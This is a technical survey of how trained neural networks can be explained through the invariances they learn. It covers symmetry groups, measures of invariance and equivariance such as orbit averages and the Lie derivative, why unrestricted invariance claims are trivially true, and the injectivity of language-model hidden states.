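# Explaining a trained model by the invariances it has learned, and the limits of such explanations

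## What an invariance is and how it can explain a model

A model has an invariance when a transformation of its input leaves some stated quantity unchanged, within a stated tolerance. The quantity may be the model's output, such as the label it gives to an image, or the activations of one layer, which are the numbers a neural network computes at one stage between input and output. For example, a face recogniser that returns the same identity when the lighting changes is invariant to that change. Networks learn many of their invariances from examples during training. One line of research tries to recover these invariances afterwards and explain the network by the input changes that leave its output or activations the same.

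### A function of distance

Some functions of two numbers, such as $f(x, y) = x^2 + y^2$, depend only on the distance of the point $(x, y)$ from the origin, $r = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$. These functions are invariant to rotation, because rotating the point about the origin by any angle doesn't change $r$ and so doesn't change $f$.

The rotations form a group, which means a set of transformations that contains the identity (a turn by zero degrees), the inverse of every member (the same turn backwards) and every composition of its members (30 degrees and then 40 degrees make 70). Applying every rotation to the point (3, 4) traces out the circle of radius 5, and this circle is the orbit of the point. A continuous family like this one grows out of a single infinitesimal step, its generator. Here the generator is the matrix that sends $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$, a direction at right angles to the line from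 the origin. Moving the point by a tiny multiple of that vector turns it by a tiny angle, and repeating the step builds up every larger rotation. The generator also puts the invariance into a form that calculus can check, namely that $f$ does not change along the step:

$$-y\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + x\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y} = 0.$$

For $x^2 + y^2$ the left side is $-2xy + 2xy$, which is zero everywhere.

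Equivariance is the broader property that transforming the input changes the output in a fixed, predictable way. For example, the function that doubles a point, $(x, y) \mapsto (2x, 2y)$, is equivariant to rotation because rotating the input by 30 degrees rotates the output by 30 degrees. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) wrote this condition for the layers of an image network as $\phi(gx) \approx M_g\,\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the activations, $g$ is the transformation, and $M_g$ is a map that must be the same for every input. Invariance is the case in which $M_g$ is the identity, so transforming the input leaves the activations approximately unchanged.

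An equivalence class of a model is the set of inputs to which it gives the same output, or the same activations at a chosen layer. For $x^2 + y^2$, the equivalence class of (3, 4) is the circle of radius 5, which is also its orbit under rotation. But the two sets can easily differ. If $f$ returns 1 inside a radius of 10 and 0 outside it, the equivalence class of (3, 4) is the whole disc of radius 10, while its orbit is still the circle of radius 5. This function is also invariant to rotation, but rotations are only a small part of the changes that leave its output the same. We therefore learn very little from the bare statement that a network "is invariant". *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, by Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, points out that the meaning of the phrase depends strongly on its context.

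### Symmetry of the data, the task and the model

A symmetry can belong to the data, the task or the trained model. The data distribution is symmetric if an input and its transformed copy are equally likely to occur. The task is symmetric if both have the same correct answer, and the model is symmetric if it gives both the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Suppose the task is to decide whether a point in the plane is more than distance 1 from the origin, and every training point lies close to the positive $x$-axis. The task is symmetric under rotation about the origin, but the training data cover only one direction. A model that has learned to check whether $x$ exceeds 1 will score well on any test set from the same strip, even though it will be wrong at (0, 2), so the test score cannot reveal this error.

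Handwritten digits raise the same problem with real images. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) consider a classifier designed to ignore 180-degree rotations. An upside-down 0 is still a 0, so they call the symmetry correct for that digit. An upside-down 6 is a 9, so there the symmetry is incorrect. An upside-down 4 never appears in the data, so there they call the symmetry extrinsic. An incorrect symmetry puts a calculable lower bound on the classifier's error, because the classifier must give every input in an orbit the same label. The best it can do is choose the most probable label in each orbit and get the rest wrong. In a small example from the paper, two inputs in one orbit have different labels and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, so no invariant classifier can have an error below 0.3.

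Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) read the case of the 6 differently in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*. They treat 6 and 9 as distinct digits that look alike, so an upside-down six is still a six. On this reading the task is symmetric, but the data are not, because people write their sixes upright. In support, they cite evidence that classifiers can separate the two digits with high accuracy. Both readings are coherent, but they differ over whether the correct label depends on the picture or on what the writer meant. Anyone who calls a model's invariance right or wrong has to choose between them.

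In the same paper, Lawrence and colleagues measure the symmetry of data directly. They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, turned half of the images by a random multiple of 90 degrees, and trained a small network to pick out the turned ones. On perfectly symmetric data, no network could beat 50%. Because a quarter of the random turns are by zero degrees, even an ideal detector could reach only 87.5%. Theirs reached 86.9%, which means that MNIST digits almost always stand upright. A digit classifier trained on the original images scored 98.8% on upright test digits and 40.7% on randomly rotated ones. A classifier trained with random rotations added (data augmentation) scored 97.6% on both. The two classifiers differ by only about one point on the ordinary test set, even though only the second is nearly invariant to rotation.

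### What an invariance explains

An invariance describes what a model discards, whereas many explanations describe what it responds to. Feature attribution, for example, is a widely used family of methods that score each input feature for its share in one particular output. For an image, the scores form a heat map over the pixels.

The function $x^2 + y^2$ shows what an invariance adds to a simple attribution method. Such a method takes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. The gradient is (6, 8) at (3, 4) and (10, 0) at (5, 0), so $y$ matters more than $x$ at the first point and not at all at the second. A reader could know both facts without noticing that the function depends only on distance from the origin. At (3, 4) the gradient is perpendicular to the rotation step $(-4, 3)$, but the reader would have to compare many points to see that the same rule holds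 at all of them. The invariance reduces the two inputs to one number, the distance $r$. The function must have the form $F(r)$, so its value at any point on a circle around the origin gives its value on the whole circle. The invariance does not determine $F$, because $\sin r$ is also unchanged by rotation.

In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) argue that users of an image network need to know both which concepts it represents and which it has learned to ignore. This is partly because a layer that discards information gives the same activations for many different images, so a picture reconstructed from those activations is only one of the images that could have produced them. They say that earlier visualisation methods did not explicitly allow for this, and that a viewer could easily mistake a detail added by the reconstruction for one the network had kept. Their method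 uses invertible networks to sample the discarded details, so the viewer sees several of the possible images.

An invariance helps explain a model only if the model also tells some inputs apart. A constant function is invariant to every change in its input, but it distinguishes nothing. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, built this requirement into their measure. They count a unit of the network as firing when its activation passes a threshold, set so that the unit fires on about 1% of random inputs. Then they slightly transform the inputs that activate the unit most and record how often it still fires. The score is this local firing rate divided by the rate on random inputs. A unit that is always active therefore scores 1, while a unit that fires on 1% of random inputs and on every transformed copy scores 100. Among single-layer autoencoders,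 which learn to reproduce their own input, the best had an average score of 32.41, so its units kept firing on roughly a third of the transformed copies. Networks in which every unit had learned nearly the same function tended to score very low.

### Early work

In 2009, Goodfellow and colleagues asked whether depth makes a network's features more invariant. Invariance rose modestly from layer to layer in stacked autoencoders. It rose much more in convolutional deep belief networks, whose design already builds in some tolerance to small shifts of the image. Lenc and Vedaldi then studied AlexNet, at the time a leading image classifier. They estimated the map $M_g$ from data and counted the channels in each layer that it left approximately unchanged. They accepted a channel as invariant only while the network's classification performance stayed within 5%. In the last convolutional layer, 99.6%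 of the channels were invariant to a left-right flip, against 18.4% for an upside-down flip and 21.9% for a quarter turn. Training had not included upside-down flips or quarter turns, and the pattern fits the idea that the network learned its invariances from its examples. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) objects that this approach handles only affine transformations, requires a separate optimisation, and gives results that are hard to interpret.

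Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, studied individual neurons in an image classifier called InceptionV1. They found ten curve detectors that are rotated copies of one another, so turning the image changes which of the ten fires. They also traced how later layers make invariant features out of equivariant ones. For example, detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads feed into a neuron that responds to a dog's head facing either way. Some families of neurons did not fit the definition of a group, either because a copy was missing or because they varied in ways, such as the length of a dog's snout, that correspond to no simple operation on the image. More recent work on the question includes *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) and *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026), which both cite Lenc and Vedaldi.

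### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that the definition of interpretability itself must be based on symmetries. They object that existing definitions provide neither a formal test of whether a model is interpretable nor principles for building one that is. They start from the informal idea that a model is interpretable if a person can predict its results, and formalize it by comparing two procedures. One can run the model and translate its answer into human terms, or translate the input into human terms and have the person answer. The model has inference equivariance if both procedures give the same result for every input.

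An earlier paper, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, took this as the definition and let it hold by degrees, for some inputs and not for others. The 2026 paper calls it essential but insufficient, and each of the three conditions it adds answers a difficulty:

- Nobody can check every input. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels already has $2^{100}$ versions, about $10^{30}$. (Both papers compare this with the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is in fact far larger, but the check is hopeless all the same.) The model must therefore work from a much smaller set of variables that keeps all the information relevant to the answer. This is information invariance.
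- A translation can go wrong. "Black" may become "noir" but may not become "un", because the translated word has to pick out the same objects. This is concept-closure invariance.
- A person may be unable to reason about the kind of function that the model computes. A student who thinks only in linear terms cannot simulate a model of exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, whereas a researcher with a larger stock of functions can. The requirement that model and user share such structure is structural invariance.

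Under this definition, an interpretable model must satisfy all four conditions, which excludes much current practice. Feature attribution fails because it works on the original input and does not guarantee a smaller set of variables. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a few active features at a time, fail because the mapping between those features and the model's answers can be arbitrary.

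Some critics hold that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability is possible, because interpretability depends on the user. Barbiero and colleagues fairly reply that three of their four conditions refer to a user explicitly. Their only answer to the objection that four symmetries may not be enough is that the framework can include more. They hypothesize that the four suffice, but they report no experiments and ask other researchers to validate their principles. They also use the word "symmetry" broadly, applying it to the compression of an image into a few variables. Such compressions have no inverse, so they do not form a group.

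The proposal also differs in purpose from recovering invariances after training. It sets requirements that a model ought to meet, which are meant to guide design. Recovery starts with a trained network and identifies what that network ignores, whether or not anyone wanted it to. A network can be exactly invariant to mirror images and fail all four of the proposal's conditions. The two projects overlap somewhat, since a rotation invariance that reduces two numbers to one is the sort of compression that information invariance requires.

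To study an invariance in a trained network, researchers first specify the transformation, the quantity that should stay the same, the range of inputs, and how much change to allow. If they know the transformation in advance, as with rotation, they can measure how much the quantity changes. Otherwise they have to discover the transformation from the network or its training data. They then need to test the candidate on inputs they didn't use to find it, because a small data set, or a network that barely responds to anything, can make an invariance appear to exist. After that, they interpret the invariance by identifying the computation inside the network that produces it.

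## Stating the claim so that it is not trivially true

Whether a model has invariances depends on how the claim is stated. A researcher who allows any transformation will always find invariances, because every smooth function of two or more inputs has infinitely many transformations that leave it unchanged, and every continuous data distribution has transformations that preserve it. Language models raise the opposite problem, because two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activations, and under a strict definition these models therefore have no invariances.

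### Every smooth function has invariances

If an input moves in the direction $v$, then $f$ changes at the rate $\nabla f \cdot v$, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient, so $f$ stays the same along any direction at right angles to its gradient. A simple recipe produces such directions. Take an antisymmetric matrix $A(x)$, in which the entry in row $i$, column $j$ is minus the entry in row $j$, column $i$. The entries may vary from point to point. Then set $v(x) = A(x)\nabla f(x)$, which gives

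$$\nabla f \cdot A\,\nabla f = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = 0,$$

because the term for $(i, j)$ cancels the term for $(j, i)$, and the diagonal entries are zero.

In two dimensions, the recipe reduces to

$$v = a(x, y)\left(-\frac{\partial f}{\partial y},\ \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right),$$

where $a$ is any function. For $x^2 + y^2$ and $a = \tfrac{1}{2}$, this is $(-y, x)$, the generator of rotations. But the recipe works just as well on $f(x, y) = x^3 + y$, which has no obvious symmetry. With $a = 1$ the direction is $(-1, 3x^2)$, and following it for a time $t$ carries the point $(x, y)$ to

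$$\left(x - t,\ \ y + x^3 - (x - t)^3\right).$$

For example, (1, 0) moves to (0, 1) at $t = 1$ and to (−2, 9) at $t = 3$, and $f$ equals 1 at all three points. These maps form a group, since moving for $t$ and then for $s$ is the same as moving for $t + s$. So $x^3 + y$ is invariant to a continuous group of transformations, but so is almost any function.

In *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux show that, under mild technical conditions, any motion $u(x)$ that preserves a function $f$ has the form $A\,\nabla f$, with $A$ an antisymmetric matrix, wherever the gradient is not zero. One such matrix is $A_{ij} = (u_i\,\partial_j f - u_j\,\partial_i f)/|\nabla f|^2$.

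The number of independent directions in which a tiny step leaves a model's outputs unchanged grows with the number of inputs. Karjol, Laxmi and AP (2026) point out in *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* that, for a single numerical output, the only restriction on these directions is that they be at right angles to the output's gradient at that point. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If a classifier computes 1,000 scores from it, there are at least 149,528 independent directions in which a tiny step changes none of the scores, whether or not the classifier has been trained.

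There is a further ambiguity, which Shaw, Magner and Moon (2024), in *Symmetry Discovery Beyond Affine Transformations*, call "seemingly unwanted freedom". If $f$ doesn't change along $v$, it doesn't change along $v$ multiplied by any function of position either. Shaw, Kunapuli and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Group Symmetry Discovery and Enforcement Using Vector Fields*, work this out for the circle. Dividing the rotation generator by $y$ gives the direction $(-1, x/y)$, which carries a point in the upper half-plane to

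$$\left(x - t,\ \sqrt{y^2 + 2tx - t^2}\right).$$

At $t = 3$ the point (3, 4) reaches (0, 5), still on the circle of radius 5. The points move along the same circles as under rotation, but at different speeds, so the distances between them change. Shaw and colleagues reply that both directions leave exactly the same functions unchanged, so either is good enough for building invariant features. That is a fair answer for their purpose, but it is less satisfactory for explaining a model, because the search has found the curves on which $f$ is constant without singling out rotation as the reason.

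The claim becomes informative once the class of transformations is fixed in advance. Karjol and colleagues define a linear symmetry by a single matrix $B$ that must satisfy $\nabla f(x) \cdot Bx = 0$ at every point $x$. Let the rows of $B$ be $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$. For $x^2 + y^2$ the condition is

$$2ax^2 + 2(b + c)xy + 2dy^2 = 0 \quad \text{for all } x, y,$$

which forces $a = d = 0$ and $c = -b$. The only solutions are multiples of the rotation generator. For $x^3 + y$ the condition is

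$$3ax^3 + 3bx^2y + cx + dy = 0 \quad \text{for all } x, y,$$

which forces all four entries to be zero. The restricted search finds rotation in one function and nothing in the other. Because it can come back empty, a positive result means something.

Shaw and colleagues instead restrict the search to isometries, the transformations that preserve the distance between any two points. This removes $(-1, x/y)$ and keeps rotation. But the invariances the search can find then depend on how one measures distance. One of their experiments replaces straight-line distance with a distance that comes from a quadratic transformation of the inputs.

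Every such class contains the identity, which leaves any function unchanged, so many search methods penalise answers close to it. *LieAugmenter* (2025) notes that when a task has no symmetry, this penalty conflicts with the part of the objective that rewards invariance, and reports finding no earlier study of how comparable methods behave in that case. *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic Lie point symmetries of differential equation systems* (2026) describes a similar problem for differential equations. Removing the candidates that have no effect on the sampled data requires an arbitrary choice of which remaining candidates represent the rest, and candidates with almost no effect would remain anyway.

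### Every continuous distribution has invariances

A map preserves a dataset's distribution if applying it to every data point leaves the distribution the same. For a density $p$ on the line and a map $g$, the condition is

$$p(x) = p(g(x))\,|g'(x)|,$$

where $|g'(x)|$ corrects for the stretching that $g$ causes. Desai, Nachman and Thaler (2021), in *Symmetry GAN*, show that every continuous density on the line passes this test for at least one map besides the identity. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution function, so that $F(x)$ is the share of the data below $x$. The map is

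$$g(x) = F^{-1}(1 - F(x)).$$

It exchanges the 10th percentile with the 90th, the 30th with the 70th, and so on, and leaves the median where it is. It preserves the density because $F$ turns the data into numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, subtracting those numbers from 1 keeps them uniform, and $F^{-1}$ turns them back into data with the original distribution.

Consider the exponential distribution, a common model of waiting times, with density $e^{-x}$ for positive $x$. Here $F(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$, so

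$$g(x) = -\ln(1 - e^{-x}).$$

This map sends 0.1 to about 2.35 and 2.35 back to 0.1. The density at $g(x)$ is $1 - e^{-x}$ and the stretching factor is $e^{-x}/(1 - e^{-x})$, so their product is $e^{-x}$, as the condition requires. The density is highest at zero and falls to the right, so it is not mirror-symmetric, but the map is still a two-way exchange that preserves it exactly.

Tombs and Lester (2022), in *A method to challenge symmetries in data with self-supervised learning*, observe that a distribution over $n$ equally likely items has $n!$ symmetries, one for each way of shuffling them. Any continuous distribution becomes uniform in suitable coordinates, and every rearrangement of a uniform distribution preserves it. They therefore test only symmetries proposed on scientific grounds and don't try to discover interesting ones from scratch.

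Desai and colleagues do want to discover symmetries, so they tighten the definition instead. They require a symmetry to preserve both the data density $p$ and a reference density $p_I$, which they call "inertial" by analogy with the inertial frames of mechanics. Their usual choice is the uniform density over the whole space. On the line, a smooth map preserves the uniform density only if $|g'(x)| = 1$ everywhere, which leaves only shifts and reflections. The artificial exchange for the exponential distribution fails this test because it stretches lengths near $x = 0.1$ by a factor of about 9.5. For a bell curve centred on zero, the same recipe gives the ordinary mirror symmetry $g(x) = -x$, which passes.

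The drawback is that the answer now depends on the reference density. Suppose that the logarithm of some positive quantity $x$ follows a bell curve centred on zero. The map $x \mapsto 1/x$ exchanges 2 with ½ and 10 with 0.1, and it preserves the density of $x$. Its slope is $-1/x^2$, so it is not a symmetry relative to a uniform density in $x$. But on a logarithmic scale the map is a reflection, so it is a symmetry relative to a uniform density in $\ln x$. Neither scale is wrong. Choosing between them means deciding whether equal differences or equal ratios count as equal, and we can't decide that from the data. Desai and colleagues argue that a field often has a natural reference, and that much of physics takes place in flat space, where the uniform density is the obvious one. They also acknowledge that some interesting physical symmetries do not preserve it.

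In two or more dimensions, a uniform reference is not enough to make the claim nontrivial, because it only requires a map to preserve area or volume, and many maps do. For any smooth density $p$ in the plane, the antisymmetric recipe gives the direction $(-\partial p/\partial y,\ \partial p/\partial x)$, which leaves $p$ unchanged. Its divergence is $-\partial^2 p/\partial x\,\partial y + \partial^2 p/\partial y\,\partial x = 0$, so moving along it also preserves area. Every smooth density in the plane therefore has a continuous family of symmetries even relative to the uniform reference. Desai and colleagues avoid this problem because SymmetryGAN, which trains a network to produce the maps, searches only linear maps that preserve volume, combined with shifts. In the plane, these have five adjustable parameters. Desai and colleagues say they chose this restriction for convenience, but it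 also prevents the search from succeeding automatically.

### Language models almost never give the same activations twice

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token, each layer computes a vector called the hidden state, and the model predicts the next token from the final hidden state of the last one. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, with probability one, a transformer gives different prompts different last-token states. (The transformer is the standard design for these models, and a map that never sends two inputs to the same place is called injective.) The theorem makes four main assumptions:

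- Each component of the network is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Common activation functions such as GELU satisfy this, but quantization, which rounds numbers to a few levels, does not.
- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- The initial weights come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
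- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' hidden states as an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the two prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere, and randomly drawn weights have zero probability of making it zero. A gradient step can't map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume, so training doesn't produce a collision, in which both prompts have the same hidden state, either. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the result holds for all of them at once. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings (the model's input vectors for them).

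Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in six trained models. They drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code, compared about 5 billion pairs of states, and counted two states as colliding if they lay within $10^{-6}$ of each other. They found no collisions. In a harder test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts whose states were closest together. By their count, this produced more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions.

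The theorem describes training in exact arithmetic. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) notes that common practices such as gradient clipping and low-precision updates fall outside such guarantees. Its tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in the deeper layers.

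Exact invariance over prompts therefore fails at the hidden state. Each equivalence class contains a single prompt, so replacing "big" with "large" puts a sentence in a different class. The theorem already holds for random weights before any training, so this is not evidence that the model has learned to attend to wording. The theorem is also consistent with the result for smooth functions, because the antisymmetric recipe needs inputs that can vary continuously. Prompts are isolated points, and the curves on which a function stays constant can pass between them.

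*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) adds that "invertible" has at least three meanings. In the strict sense, a model is invertible if it matches all possible inputs and outputs one to one. Transformers fail this test because some parts, such as normalization layers, map different vectors to the same one. Over a finite collection of texts, a model is invertible if no two texts share an output, and Badger agrees that this is almost guaranteed. In the practical sense, a model is invertible if someone can find the inverse with a feasible amount of computing, which Badger sets at about 96 hours on a V100 graphics processor.

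Badger tested the practical sense by freezing small models and training a decoder to reconstruct 512-token texts from the final hidden state of the last token. The decoder recovered 5.01% of the tokens from a transformer trained to predict the next token, 4.67% from an untrained one, and 33.5% from one trained to reproduce its own input. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed 20-token prompts perfectly from GPT-2 Small, but their algorithm used the hidden states at every position and could try candidate tokens on the model itself until one matched. The two results are compatible, because a decoder can fail to recover information that is present. Badger's result suggests that differences between prompts can exist in a form that is hard for another network to use.

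Experiments with noise also show that the difference between two hidden states can be far too small to matter, even though injectivity guarantees that they differ. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) added random noise to hidden states as a privacy defence, and exact recovery of the prompt from a single last-token state fell to zero under every defence it tested.

We can address this by stating a tolerance in a claim about invariance to wording, but the tolerance has to suit the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between any two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last, so a threshold that is strict in one layer could be loose in another.

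Alternatively, the claim can be that a later computation ignores the difference. The full list of next-token probabilities is usually too detailed to ignore it. The model computes one score per token in its vocabulary, and there are normally more scores than numbers in the hidden state. Converting the scores to probabilities loses only a shift common to all of them, so different hidden states usually give different probabilities. Even generated text keeps traces of the prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports approximately recovering a model's instructions from data that the model generated under them. A coarser result, such as the most probable token, can be exactly the same for thousands of prompts. The output of a readout that ignores certain directions in the hidden state can be too, and researchers use such readouts to look for invariant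 directions in language models.

### The five parts of a claim

A claim of invariance needs to name five things:

- The object is the quantity that should stay the same, such as a label, a probability, the activations of one layer or a data density. A classifier's label can survive a change that cuts its confidence from 99% to 51%.
- The class of transformations must be narrow enough for the search to fail. For data, it includes the reference density.
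- The range of inputs says where the claim holds. The model in the previous section that checks whether $x$ exceeds 1 gives the same answer at (3, 0) after any small rotation, but not after a quarter turn.
- The tolerance says how much change is acceptable, and whether that limit applies to the worst case, the average or some share of cases.
- The comparison shows what a noticeable change would look like. It may be a different alteration of the same inputs, an untrained network, or a task known to have no symmetry. Without one, a model that ignores everything would pass.

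The tolerance also determines how far an invariance carries over from a model to the function it approximates. If a learned function is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one everywhere and is exactly invariant to some transformation, then the true function changes by at most $2\varepsilon$ under that transformation, because the two functions can differ by up to $\varepsilon$ at both the original and the transformed input. (Shaw and colleagues prove a bound that grows with the distance moved and needs an extra assumption, but this simpler argument gives $2\varepsilon$ at any distance.) Being within $\varepsilon$ everywhere is a demanding condition, because a test set measures the error only where there are data.

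Take the vague claim "This language model ignores how a question is worded." With invented numbers, a complete version might read:

> Across 500 yes-or-no geography questions in English, replacing a question with any of ten human-written paraphrases changes the model's probability of answering "yes" by less than 0.05 in 95% of cases. Replacing one place name in the question to reverse the correct answer changes that probability by more than 0.05 in 80% of cases.

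The object is the probability of "yes", the transformations are the paraphrases, and the range is the set of English geography questions. The tolerance is a change of at most 0.05 in 95% of cases, and the comparison is with questions whose place names have been changed. Anyone can now challenge the claim by writing new paraphrases of the same questions. The claim does not cover questions in French, and it remains true even though every paraphrase produces a different hidden state.

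## Measuring invariance to a known transformation

To measure a model's invariance to a known transformation, researchers choose a layer, apply the transformation to a set of inputs and measure how much the layer's activations change. They then normalise this change by dividing it by one that would count as large. Published methods differ mainly in how they measure the change and what they divide it by, and these choices can reverse which of two models appears more invariant.

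### Why the raw change is not enough

The function $f(x, y) = x^2 + 1.1y^2$ depends almost entirely on distance from the origin. Its rate of change along the rotation step $(-y, x)$ is

$$-y \cdot 2x + x \cdot 2.2y = 0.2xy,$$

which is 0.2 at the point (1, 1). On its own, this number means little. If we multiply $f$ by 100, the derivative becomes 20, although the new function is exactly as close to rotation invariance as the old one.

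We can compare the 0.2 with the largest change that a step of the same length could cause. At (1, 1) the gradient is (2, 2.2), with length 2.97, and the rotation step is $(-1, 1)$, with length 1.41. A step of that length has the greatest effect when it points along the gradient, where the rate of change is 2.97 × 1.41, or about 4.2. The rotation derivative is about 5% of that. By contrast, the function $0.2y$ also has a rotation derivative of 0.2 at (1, 1), but its largest possible change is only 0.28, so the ratio is 71%. For a step $v$, the ratio is

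$$\frac{|\nabla f \cdot v|}{|\nabla f|\,|v|},$$

which is 0 when the step is at right angles to the gradient and 1 when it is parallel to it.

The ratio also has to be an average over many inputs, because the rotation derivative of $f$ is zero at (1, 0) even though $f$ is not invariant.

For images, the largest possible change is a debatable baseline, because the direction that changes a classifier's output fastest usually looks like faint noise that no camera would produce. Compared with that noise, a rotation can seem harmless and still change the label. Researchers therefore often compare the transformation's effect with the distance between unrelated images or with the effect of an ordinary alteration. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) does the latter, comparing a network's response to a transformation that preserves the correct answer with its response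 to a generic one. It finds that deep networks learn such invariances gradually, layer by layer.

### Averaging over an orbit

Kvinge and colleagues measure how far the activations spread as an input moves around its orbit. For a finite group $G$ and a set of inputs $D$, their measure of invariance in a layer $f$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(f, G) = \frac{1}{M} \cdot \frac{1}{|D|\,|G|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{g \in G} m\big(f(gx),\, \bar f(x)\big),$$

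where $\bar f(x)$ is the average of $f$ over the orbit of $x$, $m$ is a distance, and $M$ is the average distance between the activations of different inputs. Zero means perfect invariance. They call the general version, which also covers equivariance, the G-empirical equivariance deviation.

The result depends on which transformations are in the group. If we rotate the point (1, 1) by quarter turns, $x^2 + 1.1y^2$ is always 2.1, so the deviation is zero. If we add the eighth turns, it also takes the values 2.0 and 2.2, and the average deviation, before dividing by $M$, rises to 0.05.

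Kvinge and colleagues divide by $M$ because the scale of a layer's activations is arbitrary. Doubling every activation and halving the weights of the classifier that takes them as input would leave the model's outputs unchanged, but would double the measure if it were not divided by $M$. They also put a circular mask over every image first, because rotating a square image by 45 degrees produces artefacts at the corners.

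In their main comparison, Kvinge and colleagues used ten ordinary convolutional networks, trained on randomly rotated digits, and ten networks with equivariance to eighth turns built in. All twenty scored over 98% on test digits. The equivariant networks had the more invariant features by Euclidean distance, but the ordinary networks did by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. When Kvinge and colleagues left out the division by $M$, the equivariant networks were ahead on cosine similarity too. The ordinary networks had spread different digits further apart, which made the rotated copies of a digit look close by comparison even though they were no more tightly grouped.

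Other comparisons also depended on the measure:

- Untrained networks had the least invariant features but the most invariant output probabilities, probably because an untrained network responds weakly to any input.
- On satellite images of ships, networks trained from scratch had more invariant features than networks that started from pretrained weights, but their output probabilities gave no clear ranking.
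- A network trained without labels by a method called DINO was more or less invariant to mirror images than two networks trained with labels, depending on the distance.

Unnormalised measures show how far a transformed copy moves, while normalised ones show whether it stays closer to the original than other images do. Both kinds are valid, so anyone claiming that one model is more invariant than another needs to specify which kind they are using.

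### The Lie derivative

An orbit average requires a list of transformations. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid the list by taking an infinitesimal step along the generator. Let $g_t$ be the transformation by an amount $t$, such as a rotation by $t$ radians. The Lie derivative is

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\,\rho(g_t)^{-1} f(g_t x)\,\Big|_{t=0},$$

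where $\rho(g_t)^{-1}$ undoes the change that the output ought to show. For a layer whose activations should turn with the image, this means turning the image slightly, computing the activations, turning them back, and recording how fast they change. For invariance there is nothing to undo, and the Lie derivative of $x^2 + 1.1y^2$ under rotation is the $0.2xy$ found above. Gruver and colleagues square the length of $\mathcal{L}f(x)$, divide by the number of outputs and average over the data. They call the result the local equivariance error.

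This error measures raw change, without comparing it to the largest possible change. Gruver and colleagues apply it to class probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 in every classifier, so the errors of different models are at least on the same scale.

The Lie derivative also obeys a chain rule. If $h$ is the first part of a network and $f$ is the rest, then

$$\mathcal{L}(f \circ h)(x) = (\mathcal{L}f)(h(x)) + J_f\,(\mathcal{L}h)(x),$$

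where $J_f$ is the matrix of the rates at which $f$ responds to its inputs. The total error is the error that $f$ introduces plus the error that $h$ introduces, after $f$ has amplified or damped it. Applying the rule repeatedly gives each layer's contribution to the error of the whole network.

Errors in different layers can cancel. In an example from Kvinge and colleagues, one layer sends $(x, y)$ to $(2x, y)$ and the next sends $(u, v)$ to $(u + 2v)/4$. Neither layer respects a swap of its two inputs, but together they compute $(x + y)/2$, which is exactly invariant to it. A large error in one layer therefore does not prove that the model has a large error. If a layer is exactly invariant, however, everything computed from its output is too.

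### Aliasing in convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network slides the same small filters across an image, so it should handle shifted images well. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, which gives no such guarantee. Gruver and colleagues measured 410 trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and Mixers, which also use patches. More accurate models had lower translation error. Among models of similar accuracy, the three designs did not differ significantly in this error, and many transformers had lower error than many convolutional networks.

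Gruver and colleagues attribute most of the error to aliasing, which occurs when a layer keeps too few samples to record a fine pattern. Suppose a row of 16 pixels contains a pattern of 6 waves, and a layer keeps every second pixel. The 8 remaining values are identical to those of a coarser pattern of 2 waves. If the original pattern moves right by two-thirds of a pixel, the 8 values change as if the coarser pattern had moved left by two pixels. Later layers therefore receive a pattern that has moved three times as far as the original, in the opposite direction.

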